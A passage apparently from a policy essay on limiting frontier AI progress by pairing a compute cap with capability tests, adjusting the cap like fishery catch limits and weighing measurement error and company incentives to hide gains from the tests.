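The adjustment deals with the main weakness of a compute cap. Suppose the government wants scores on the Epoch index to rise by eight points a year, about half the rate that Epoch AI has measured at the frontier. If scores rise by six points instead of four in the first six months, the government can raise the minimum for serving customers, which leaves less compute for research. It doesn't need to know whether the extra progress came from better algorithms, better data or more researchers, or to estimate the elasticity of substitution. Managers of Australia's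 northern prawn fishery did something similar when they lowered their target because the remaining boats were fishing harder.

Each limit also partly makes up for the other's weaknesses. If a company hides some of a model's abilities from the tests, the compute limit still restricts how much more capable it can make its models. If a company discovers a much more efficient method, the tests should reveal the improvement, though perhaps only after it has trained the model. The government would therefore need to leave a wide margin below the level it considered dangerous.

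Measurement errors would make the adjustments erratic. Reasonable methods give widely different estimates of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and a regulator using such uncertain figures might tighten the limit in one half of the year and loosen it in the next. Companies would then have trouble planning their research and would start to doubt the tests, as fishers lose faith in catch limits that keep changing for no apparent reason.

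The government would also have to decide whose progress to measure. If it tightened every company's limit whenever the best model improved too fast, the company that built that model would get all of the benefit but bear only part of the burden, like a boat racing for a shared catch. If it adjusted each company's limit separately, a company that found a better method would lose compute, so it would have a strong reason to keep the improvement from showing up in the tests.
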